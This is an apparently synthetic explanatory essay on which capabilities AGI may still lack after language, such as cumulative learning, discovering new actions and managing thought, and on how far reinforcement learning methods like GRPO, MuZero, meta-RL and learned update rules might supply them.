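# Cumulative learning, new actions and the management of thought: what AGI may still lack after language, and whether reinforcement learning can supply it

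## The capabilities thought to be missing after language, and the dispute over scaling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. There is no universally accepted test for it, and researchers have long disagreed about what existing systems lack. In *How Might AI Progress in the Future?*, a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, listed several conceptual breakthroughs he thought were still needed for human-level AI. One was language and the common sense needed to understand it. The others were cumulative learning, in which earlier knowledge makes later learning faster; discovering actions, or finding new units of behaviour to plan with; and managing mental activity, or deciding what to think about, for how long, and when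 to stop and act.

Within a few years, programs that had learnt from text were writing fluent prose, and attention turned to the other three capabilities on the list. Some people expected these to arrive as the programs grew. Others looked to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial with a numerical reward, and still others thought each capability would need its own idea.

The programs in question are language models, neural networks that take in text and give a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In training, the network is run over an enormous body of writing, and each prediction is compared with the token that actually followed. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. To write, the model picks a token,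 appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. It can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the window, but its weights don't change, so it loses the pattern once the examples are gone. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve a goal. A base model is not an agent by itself, but software can make it part of one by carrying out the commands it writes and feeding the results back into the window.

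### Russell's list and its versions

Russell arrived at his list of breakthroughs by imagining that the field's leading experts worked as one team, with unlimited resources, and combined their best ideas in a single system. He was sure that the system would fail in the real world, because it would not understand what was going on and could not foresee the consequences of its own actions. Bigger computers would not help, since a faster machine would only give the wrong answer sooner. The breakthroughs are the repairs that such a system would need. He did not claim that his list was complete, and wrote that after these "there may be more, but not very many more".

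Language comes first on the list because it would give a machine access to everything that people have already found out. Much of that knowledge is in the words themselves. "Copper" refers to a collection of atoms about which one can learn general laws of density, conductivity and melting point. "Arglebarglium", a word Russell made up, refers to an equally large collection of atoms picked at random, about which there is almost nothing to learn. A machine that could really read would gain the useful categories people have worked out over thousands of years. The obstacle was that reading requires knowledge, which comes mostly from reading. Russell's example of an attempt to overcome this was NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a Carnegie Mellon University program that read the web from 2010 to 2018 and collected over 120 million beliefs. It had confidence in only 3 per cent of them. Human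 experts had to keep removing errors from the rest, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

The example of cumulative learning is the detection of gravitational waves in September 2015 by LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. The physicists knew what shape of signal to look for because they had general relativity, which rested on concepts of mass, acceleration and field that earlier scientists had worked out and written down. One could describe this whole history as a single mapping from everything humans have ever sensed to a hypothesis about some computer screens, but Russell denied that any learner could find that mapping from the raw data.

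He saw two abilities missing here. The first is working out which inputs matter to a new problem. A person can tell, without being a traffic expert, that the day of the week and the baseball fixtures belong in a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge but not in a model of colliding black holes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of knowledge, which narrows down the hypotheses worth considering, an overhypothesis. The second ability is making new concepts. A robot watching people play backgammon might notice that they usually move one or two pieces but sometimes move three or four. If it can define "doubles", a roll in which the two dice match, its account of the rules becomes much shorter. Programs of 2019 could do this in simple cases, but a complex theory has too many possible new concepts to search through in the same way.

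Russell thought the discovery of actions was the most important step. He estimated that a doctorate takes about a trillion actions, counting each motor command that moves a finger on a keyboard as one. People plan instead with much larger actions that their language and culture already provide, such as buying a plane ticket, and a dozen of these can cover a summer of archaeology in Nepal. In 1910, a plane journey took research, letter writing and negotiation with aeronautical pioneers. It became a single action that a person could decide to take only later.

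Programs could already plan with a hierarchy of actions if somebody supplied it, but they could not build one themselves. In his view, training a robot to stand up by rewarding it for getting its head farther from the ground would not count, because the engineers have supplied the idea of standing. He wanted a robot that starts out knowing only that it can send currents to its motors, and discovers for itself that standing up is a useful action because walking, reaching and seeing over walls all start from there.

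The case for the last item begins with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. For each move it carried out millions or billions of small computations, each of which added a branch to a tree of possible continuations and evaluated the position at its end. Choosing which branch to extend next is a way of managing thought, and it is feasible because the computations are all alike. Russell estimates that Lee probably made no more than a few thousand computations per move, but they were of many kinds. Lee could divide the board into separate fights, aim to keep a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves because none of them met a threat. Nobody knew how to organise such a mixture in a machine, and AlphaGo's uniform scheme could not work in a world where decisions extend over billions of small steps.

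This list is an expert's judgment of why a hypothetical system would fall short, and its items are probably less distinct than the chapter headings suggest. Russell himself did not always divide them the same way. In an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he kept language, cumulative learning and the management of computation, but replaced discovering actions with "reasoning and planning over long time scales", which he now called the most important. He said that AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, while driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions, which people handle by thinking at dozens of levels of abstraction.

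The two versions are closer than they sound, since the levels make the long plan possible, but they are different tests. An agent that has read about plane tickets, unit tests and grant applications could carry out a long project using only units that people invented. It would pass the test of long-range planning without having discovered any actions. Much of the later disagreement about how far language models have come depends on which version someone has in mind.

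In *If We Succeed*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) named three areas that needed breakthroughs: language understanding, decision-making over long timescales, and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. He no longer listed the management of mental activity, but he may not have meant to withdraw it, since he gave the last two areas only as examples from a larger number. His view of scaling had not changed. The language models of the day processed in a few days thousands of times more text than any person has ever read, yet he still found their understanding brittle and often parrot-like, which suggested to him that more data and computing power would not be enough.

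### The exchange of 2020

Others read the same models differently. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it presented in 2020, only to predict the next token, yet the model could do some arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that the variety of the training text forced the model to learn how to learn. If that is right, a base model already had part of cumulative learning, at least while the examples stayed in its context window.

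That October a group of OpenAI researchers published a paper that made growth look still more promising. gwern (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, posted a link to it on the AI Alignment Forum. The researchers had trained models of many sizes on text, images, video and other data, and found that the error in prediction followed one formula:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here L is the average error, x is the amount of computation (or of data, or the size of the model), and x₀ and α are constants for each kind of data. The second term shrinks steadily as x grows. L∞ is the error that remains however large x becomes, which the researchers interpret as randomness in the data itself. The formula can be used to estimate how well a larger model will predict, but not what else the model will be able to do. Two commenters on gwern's post disagreed about those other abilities,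 using Russell's list as their measure.

One of them, a sceptic about scaling, started from the view that the capabilities are separable, so a machine can have one at human level and be hopeless at the others. In the sceptic's view, predicting text exercises language and had also brought some progress on cumulative learning, though reinforcement learning might have to help there. It had brought no progress on discovering actions or on managing mental activity over a long plan. The sceptic considered these problems just as hard as language, so no trivial extension of GPT-3 would solve them. A model with human-level text prediction would therefore leave two breakthroughs still to make, or maybe three. The sceptic still thought such a model might change the world about as much as nuclear power did, though less than the Industrial Revolution did, and that talking to it might be like talking to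 someone articulate who has amnesia.

The argument depends almost entirely on whether fluent language can be separated from abilities such as planning. The sceptic thought people find this hard to believe because language and purposeful action have always come together in human beings, so anyone who tries to imagine a machine with perfect language pictures a person in a box. Russell offers some support when he remarks that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. But people built each of those programs for one job, unlike a network that has learnt from nearly everything people write about. The sceptic also admitted that nobody has a clear idea how modular intelligence is, and that a text predictor might turn out to plan in a humanlike way.

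The other commenter was already worried about the subject. Earlier in the year, in a forum question titled *Where is human level on text prediction*, they had suggested that predicting internet text might be "HLAGI-complete", meaning that only a human-level AGI could do it as well as a human. Text draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a predictor that matched people would have had to learn all of these about as well as people have. On this view, the capabilities can't be separated in practice, because the training text combines them.

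The same thread contains a test of that claim. Its author wrote that if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, the hypothesis would be pretty much false, since GPT-3 was plainly not an AGI. At the time nobody could say whether it did. One widely shared comparison used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing between, so lower is better. It gave 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans, but the human figure came from a different collection of text, so it was not comparable with the other two. A participant nevertheless used the comparison to estimate that reaching human level would take about 2.2 million times the computation of GPT-3. That would happen in 2027 if the largest projects kept growing at their recent pace, or around 2038 if one waited for the cost to fall to a billion dollars.

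Language models had already passed human level at predicting text. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) reports two experiments on ordinary web text, one measuring how often the first guess was right and the other measuring perplexity. People did consistently worse than fairly small language models on both. Goldstein and colleagues had found much the same that year, in what the paper treats as the closest earlier study. The pooled guesses of 50 people were right for 28 per cent of words, against 36 per cent for GPT-2.

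So the hypothesis in its original form is false, because small models beat people at the prediction game but had none of the other capabilities on Russell's list. A participant in the 2020 thread had guessed why this might happen. Models learn many frequent, low-level regularities of text that people ignore because they don't matter to them, and the gains from these can outweigh a poor grasp of the argument. A weaker claim survives, that removing the last and hardest part of the prediction error requires logic and causation, so a model that keeps improving must eventually learn them. Comparing models' scores with people's can neither refute this claim nor show how large the model would have to be.

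### Tree search over messages

The second commenter's argument in the exchange did not depend on the strong hypothesis. The commenter replied that a text predictor alone might well not be an agent, but someone could retrain it as one fairly easily, or build it into a larger system with tree search. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, combines tree search with a network that predicts who will win. The commenter added that if neither approach worked immediately, a good enough text predictor would make so much money that the resulting investment would lead to AGI anyway.

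The sceptic expected tree search on top of a much larger GPT to produce humanlike language but remarkably stupid behaviour as an agent. Go has a small, fixed set of legal moves, whereas the actions open to an agent in the world keep changing, and the agent doesn't know all of them. A plan of the kind people make over decades would also run to millions of separate messages. The two agreed that this was probably where they differed.

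Some arithmetic helps to show who was right about what. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20 possible 20-token messages, or about 10^94. Two messages in a row already allow more combinations than the 10^170 positions that Russell gives for the whole game of Go, and no computer can search that many. But almost all of these messages are gibberish, and language models are good at telling gibberish from sensible text. If a model proposes 5 candidate messages at each turn, a ten-turn plan can take 5^10 forms, or about 9.8 million. That is well within the range of the search that AlphaGo made for a single move, though each step would take far more computation because a large model has to write it.

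The number of possible actions is therefore a weaker objection than the sceptic thought, because the language model reduces that number before the search begins.

If a plan runs to a thousand turns, five candidates a turn make about 10^699 plans, and the problem is as hopeless as before. Even planning ten turns ahead is optimistic if someone is answering, because five likely replies to each message turn the 9.8 million plans into 95 trillion possible conversations. The planner needs bigger steps to make a long plan manageable. Twelve steps with five options each make about 244 million plans, whether a step is a message or a month's work. This is Russell's argument for high-level actions again, and the language model helps only to the extent that it has read about suitable actions.

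The candidates may also leave out the best action. Suppose, for illustration, that the best message is among the five candidates on nine turns out of ten, independently each time. The chance that the tree contains the best ten-turn plan is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and in the other cases no amount of searching will find it. The model generates what people tend to write, so it is most likely to omit an action that hardly anyone has thought of, which is the kind of action Russell wanted machines to discover.

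The system also needs a way to score a finished plan. In Go the rules determine who has won, but a plan in the world requires a predictor of success. The sceptic imagined using a language model for this, probably with the help of a learned reward model, and thought that an open-ended search to go with it would be at least as hard a problem. The numbers above show that a search over messages can be small enough to run, but not how good the predictor would be or whether the search would find anything good.

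### Learning without separate breakthroughs

Even if everything on the list is required, people may not have to invent it. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Berkeley centre that Russell leads, made this objection in the *Alignment Newsletter* when the book was new. He agreed with much of the book but could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs that Russell outlined. He pointed to a proposal for AI-generating algorithms, in which learning would also produce the network designs, the learning rules and the training problems. He thought that the research programmes of OpenAI and DeepMind rested on a similar belief, which neither lab had quite stated. He cared how powerful AI would be developed because that affects the risks. If agents come out of a learning process, people have to ask whether an agent's goals are the ones they trained it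 for. Shah suspected that this question would not arise if progress happened the way Russell pictured it.

Shah described a possibility but did not demonstrate it. Russell's own chapter offers him some support, though. Russell explained that the space of possible new concepts is too large to search, but he found it intriguing that deep networks for vision somehow find useful intermediate features, such as eyes, legs and stripes, with very simple learning algorithms. He also thought that the discovery of actions could come at any moment, just from putting existing ideas together in the right way. That view is not very far from Shah's.

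Language has since become Shah's strongest example. Russell had expected progress to come from hand-coded starting knowledge, better ways of representing facts, and better handling of uncertainty about meaning. Instead, a generic network trained on a great deal of text, only to predict the next token, overcame the circular dependence between reading and knowledge. Nobody had to solve the problem NELL had failed to solve in the form its builders had posed it.

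Training on text may not supply the other three capabilities as it did language. A corpus of text directly records language use, so a model that predicts text practises that skill. But the corpus is a poor record of how its writers managed their thinking. A published proof, for example, leaves out the two weeks spent on the wrong lemma and the decision to give it up. The corpus is also limited to actions that somebody has already performed or described. If learning is to supply the remaining capabilities, it will probably need a source of data other than finished text, and trial with reward is the obvious candidate.

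### What the later agents settled

The argument changed little for some years after the forum. At the end of 2023, *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) still described two possibilities. If larger language models, with some additions, kept getting better and more general, there was reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive work by 2040 or much sooner. Otherwise, AGI looked much further away.

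Developers trained the agents that came next in two stages, first on text, as before, and then by reinforcement learning, for instance on programming tasks where a computer can check the result. Neither side in 2020 had described this exactly. The second commenter came closer by remarking that someone could "fairly easily" retrain a text predictor as an agent, but overlooked how much training that would take. The sceptic had also mentioned reinforcement learning, as a possible help with cumulative learning and as a wrapper for domains with a constrained set of actions, but had not expected it to go very far beyond those domains.

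The sceptic was right that growth alone would not turn text prediction into competent agency, but wrong in the larger forecast. Agents that can work on software for hours are not humanlike talkers with stupid behaviour, and their development did not have to wait for a separate theory of planning. Reinforcement learning is decades older than GPT-3, so the advance came largely from combining existing methods, much as Russell had allowed for in the case of actions. The agents' success at these tasks does not show whether they have acquired the capabilities on Russell's list or manage long tasks without them.

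Later lists of missing capabilities no longer include language, and learning has moved to the top. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with model answers and reasoning for the exact skills they want a model to have. This recalls the expert systems of earlier decades, when experts put their knowledge into code by hand. The paper argues that models that need so much tailored material must still lack "the critical core of learning" that an AGI would have, which amounts to cumulative learning. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because a company might pay for tailored examples as the quickest way to a product, even if the model could have learned the same skills more slowly without them. The paper's own conclusion is modest, a slight shift towards longer timelines.

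*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate, proposes a narrower candidate, the ability to gain ideas "originarily". A learner does this when it reaches an idea by itself rather than copying it, even if others have had the idea before. On this account, children mostly form their concept of a chair on their own and attach the word afterwards, whereas language models and image generators don't form concepts this way. Russell's robot at the backgammon board would qualify because it had to invent doubles, even though every player knows about them. The proposal takes one half of what Russell meant by cumulative learning and makes it the whole test of whether AGI is near. The ability is also hard to test for. A model that has read most of what people have published could have copied almost any idea an examiner might think of, so a convincing test would need concepts that are new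 to the examiners as well.

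## What reinforcement learning is, and what makes it advanced

A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so it could learn things that finished text leaves out. How much it learns in practice depends on the kind of reinforcement learning. The kind that developers have documented for language models is fairly simple, and "advanced" covers at least six additions to it.

### States, actions and returns

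The standard formalism divides an agent's activity into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that bears on what happens next. It picks an action, receives a reward (a number, very often zero) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule for picking, nowadays usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

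G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets it to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one. If the same discount applied to each of Russell's trillion motor commands, a doctorate would be worth practically nothing to a student about to start it.

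Moving γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight but leaves a harder problem, called credit assignment. Suppose a program loses a chess game at move 60 because of a blunder at move 23. Its only reward is a −1 at the end, so it can't tell from the reward which move was the blunder. It has to play many games to detect that those with the blunder tend to end worse, because differences in all the other moves add noise to the comparison, and longer games add more of it.

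Many algorithms reduce the noise with a value function, a second network that predicts the return from each state. If the prediction drops sharply after move 23, the algorithm can make that move less likely and leave the others alone. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the agent could have expected. But the value function has to learn from the same late rewards, so it isn't much help early in training.

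The formalism also starts from a given set of actions. This set is typically written as A, as in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), and the agent selects one member at each step. Learning changes the probability of each action, but nothing in the formalism adds a new one. For Russell's robot, A contains the currents it can send to its motors. The robot may well learn a policy that gets it upright, but this does not make "stand up" a single action that it can choose or try out in a plan. For a language model, A is the vocabulary. The model can produce any possible text, but each decision is still only about the next token. Discovering actions, in Russell's sense, therefore requires an addition to the formalism, such as options, which are learned courses of behaviour that an agent can choose as if they were single actions.

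### Rewarding a language model

When the agent is a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes only after the last token. It is called verifiable if an automatic check computes it, for instance by giving 1 to an answer that matches the known solution and 0 to any other.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value function alongside the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons to avoid this. The value function is typically another network of about the same size, which costs a great deal of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one carries a reward. The paper's alternative, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another:

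1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A checker, or a learned reward model, scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
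6. The changed model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The advantage of answer i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r). The program also limits how far one update can move the probability of any token, and the original form of GRPO penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and only one is correct. The mean score is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. If seven were correct, each would get +0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65. The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so a lucky success on a hard question has a large effect.

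Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct answer contains two pages of pointless algebra before the step that solves the problem, the update makes the algebra more likely along with that step. GRPO relies on averaging to handle this credit-assignment problem. Pointless algebra also appears in wrong answers, where the update makes it less likely, and over many groups the two effects tend to cancel. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which assigns credit more precisely but needs a second model that can judge unfinished reasoning.

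The gains in that first experiment were moderate. The researchers took a model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on worked solutions, and gave it about 144,000 school and competition questions. They sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on the easier GSM8K.

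### When every answer fails

If none of the 8 answers is correct, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, so the model learns nothing from reward on that question. If training also penalizes drift, only that penalty remains, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this can make the model worse on hard questions. A group in which every answer is correct gives no reward signal either, but the model has less to learn from that question.

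The chance that a group contains both outcomes is easy to calculate. If the model solves a question with probability p, and its attempts are independent, a group of G answers gives a signal with probability

s = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For small p, this chance is close to G × p, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With 8 answers per group and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.8 per cent, so the model would have to write roughly 125 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one group it can learn from. At a success rate of 1 in 10 the chance is 57 per cent, and at 1 in 2 it is 99 per cent. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the useful band, because at least 83.2 per cent of groups in that range should give a signal.

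A large share of a hard problem set can fall outside the band. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a set on which a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The paper calls the region of near-zero success the "dead zone". In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This doesn't show that these failed problems caused the poor performance, since a weaker model fails on more problems anyway. The band also moves during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that fewer questions teach the model anything as it improves, and recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step.

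"No success, no signal" is strictly true only of a single question with an all-or-nothing reward. The model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on easier ones may lift its success rate on a hard one above zero. Partial credit can also distinguish a near miss from nonsense. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening of a reference solution and lets it finish, adjusting the length of the opening to keep the success rate at a useful level. This let the model learn from many problems that had given no signal. But the method needs an existing solution, and there is none for an action that nobody has thought of.

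### What more computation buys

Developers have greatly increased the computation they use for this sort of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which was only 3.75 per cent of the computation for its earlier training on text. The paper also reports a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. The study itself used over 400,000 GPU-hours to investigate whether the gains from additional computation are predictable.

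For the most part it was. With the model and the training questions fixed, the pass rate R rose with computation C along an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the best recipe in the study, so training achieves 90 per cent of the possible gain at 3 times C_mid and 99 per cent at about 10 times. In the largest run, on maths problems with a model of 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000.

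The ceiling applies to a particular set-up, not to reinforcement learning in general. In one early comparison, computing the network's last layer with more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches raised it too. A much larger model passed the small one's final performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning computation, so what a model has learned from text affects how far reinforcement learning can improve it. Many other choices that practitioners argue over, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how fast the run approached the ceiling. Removing one component at a time from the finished ScaleRL recipe also made little difference to the ceiling.

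Dropping the dead groups described in the previous section, those with unanimous results, from each batch led to a higher ceiling. So did permanently removing any question the model answered correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

Khatri and colleagues measured these results on 1,000 held-out questions from the same maths collection as the training questions, so the curves predict how well a model will do on similar questions. A run on maths and programming together also followed the predicted curves, but the study leaves agents that act over many turns to future work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) later derived conditions under which an S-shaped curve or a straight line against the logarithm of computation should fit. They found that the reliability of the forecasts varied with the training mixture and the subject of the test. Nobody can yet use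 such a curve to predict how much computation would produce an agent that discovers its own actions.

### Planning in a learned model

GRPO is model-free, which here means the agent learns what to do without learning to predict the results of its actions. Model-based reinforcement learning adds such a predictor, usually called a world model, and lets the agent try out actions in it. Russell's imagined system lacked this kind of foresight.

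AlphaZero could look ahead in Go because its programmers gave it the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that looks ahead without being given them. One network turns what MuZero observes into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A second takes this state and a possible action and computes the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third estimates which actions are promising and what return to expect. MuZero runs a tree search over the predicted states, acts, and then trains all three networks together to match the rewards it observed and the improved choices the search produced. The internal state only has to support these predictions, so it need not describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for average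 performance across 57 Atari video games.

DreamerV3, the system of Hafner and colleagues, uses its world model differently, to train its policy. The model predicts 16 steps at a time, and the policy is trained on these imagined sequences, with a value function to estimate the rewards beyond them. When it acts for real, DreamerV3 does no lookahead and takes the action the policy proposes. With the same settings, it beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a prepared sequence of lessons. This is a notable result for exploration because rewards are sparse and getting a diamond takes many preparatory steps.

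In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as the real rules, even in searches far longer than those used in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulated continuations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go. Both programs also plan in the units they are given, such as a move or a button press. People also set the amount of search in advance, so in board games MuZero ran 800 simulations per move, whether the move was obvious or critical.

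### Learning to adapt, and learning the learning rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an agent that performs its trained task well but is bad at working out what a new situation requires. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent to work this out. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes it as two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts a network's weights over many related tasks. In the inner loop, the agent has to adapt to one of these tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent holds what it learns about a new task in its running memory. The tasks in that study were sets of four slot machines whose payouts drifted, so the agent had to keep checking whether the machine it had been choosing was still the best.

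An invented example shows why the reward has to cover more than one attempt. Door A always gives a reward of 0.5. Door B gives 1 on every attempt in 40 per cent of sessions, and nothing in the rest. An agent with one attempt should choose door A, since door B gives only 0.4 on average. An agent with five attempts should try door B first and switch to door A if it gives nothing. Its total reward is then 3.2 on average, compared with 2.5 for always choosing door A. Training on single attempts therefore teaches the agent never to try door B.

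The most ambitious demonstration of meta-RL is AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). It trained on tasks from a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, then adapted to unfamiliar ones about as fast as trained human players. In a language model, the context window can serve as the running memory. *MAGE* (2026) trains language agents over several consecutive episodes, keeping earlier attempts and the agent's written reflections in the window, and reports better results than earlier methods, including against new opponents. GPT-3 developed a similar ability to learn from its prompt as a by-product of training on text, whereas meta-RL explicitly rewards that ability. What the agent learns in the inner loop is still lost when the window is cleared, so meta-RL makes learning faster but not cumulative.

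People designed the update rules in all these systems, including GRPO's instruction to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the team's *Nature* paper, describes how a computer learned the rule instead. Each agent in a large population plays its own game, and a shared "meta-network" uses the agent's predictions and rewards to compute how the agent should change. The meta-network starts out random, so the rule does too. The researchers measure how well the agents end up performing, adjust the meta-network in the way that would have made them perform better, and repeat. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified, and some of these came to anticipate large rewards.

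A rule discovered on 57 Atari games worked without modification on two other collections of games, and a rule discovered on all three collections did well on others, including the dungeon game NetHack. The learned rules matched or beat the best hand-designed ones on several hard benchmarks, and they improved as the researchers added more varied games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) pursued a similar idea earlier, and compares its goal to one part of the AI-generating algorithms that Shah had in mind. DiscoRL is the best evidence so far for his view that learning can replace some of the conceptual work. However, a new agent trained with the rule still starts with no knowledge of earlier games, so the rule improves learning in general but doesn't let the agent use what was learned in one subject to learn the next.

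### Tasks, skills and continued learning

Training can also work without a fixed list of tasks. Usually, a program generates many candidate tasks and picks those that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so that the reward varies enough for the agent to learn from it. AdA used an automated curriculum of roughly this kind, but people built the world and the scheme for describing tasks in it. Even 10⁴⁰ variations on that scheme may leave out most of what matters outside that world.

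Learning skills means finding sequences of behaviour worth keeping as units. An algorithm can do this by training several small policies, each with a condition for stopping, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a 2021 system by Veeriah and colleagues that discovers such units on its own. Of the six additions, skill learning is the most directly relevant to Russell's missing actions.

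The last is to keep learning as the tasks change. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters continuously, switching the task every 200 steps from checking facts to predicting the output of programs and then to physics. Ordinary reinforcement learning managed the first task but stalled on the second, where accuracy rose from 18.5 per cent to a peak of only 21.1 per cent. The paper's own method, which alternates between updating the weights by reward and rewriting the model's prompts using written criticism of its attempts, reached 39.8 per cent on the same task. Because the prompts hold some of the task-specific information, the weights have to change less, which also seems to reduce forgetting. Three tasks are a short sequence, but the stall is some evidence against the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning could support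 a lifetime of learning if it only ran for longer.

### What developers have disclosed

Only ordinary reinforcement learning has a clear public record of use in leading language models. OpenAI and DeepSeek have described using it to train models that reason at length before they answer, and Moonshot AI has described using it to train agents that use tools. DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax have published enough detail for Khatri and colleagues to compare versions of their recipes. Training an agent on long tasks with tools is a substantial extension, but it isn't advanced in the sense used here if people set the tasks and the reward depends on the result of each attempt.

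The other systems in this section are research systems. MuZero, DreamerV3, AdA and DiscoRL learned in games and simulated worlds, while MAGE and the fast-slow method are experiments on language models outside any frontier product. Developers treat much of their training as a trade secret, so a company could train a model across several episodes, or let a program choose its next tasks, without announcing it. A lack of public reports and a model's success at long tasks are therefore equally weak evidence about whether frontier models of 2026 use these methods.

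## Cumulative learning with stored notes and long context

An agent with fixed weights loses what it worked out in a session once its context window is cleared. To prevent this, many systems in 2026 save the useful parts as text, in some form, and add them back to the model's context later. Whether this counts as cumulative learning depends on how the term is defined.

### A definition and a test

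In cumulative learning, earlier knowledge speeds up the learning of new concepts, theories and skills. People often confuse this with knowing a lot, remembering facts or learning in context. An encyclopaedia holds a great deal of knowledge but can't use it to learn more. An assistant that can repeat a client's address next week doesn't learn anything else more easily as a result. In-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its context window, can be very fast but doesn't last beyond the session.

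Continual learning, the research area closest to cumulative learning, means learning from a stream of new tasks or facts without losing old abilities. Cumulative learning needs this because a system can't build on what it has lost. But retention alone isn't enough, since a system could keep a thousand separate facts and the next one could still be as hard to learn as the first. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field's history, argues that researchers concentrated on the wrong problems for years, even though continual learning is one of the areas where AI seems furthest behind people.

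A test follows from the definition. Give a system a hundred related tasks in a row, and see whether the hundredth takes less data or effort than the first because of what the earlier ones taught. The word "because" calls for a control, as the last task may simply be easy. So a fresh copy of the system should attempt the hundredth task too, and the saving is

S = 1 − (effort with experience / effort when fresh)

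If the fresh copy needs 40 attempts and the experienced one needs 10, S is 0.75. The hundredth task must also differ from the earlier ones, or a lookup table would pass. The saving should keep growing with more tasks. If it levels off after the third, the system has probably learnt how the test works and little else.

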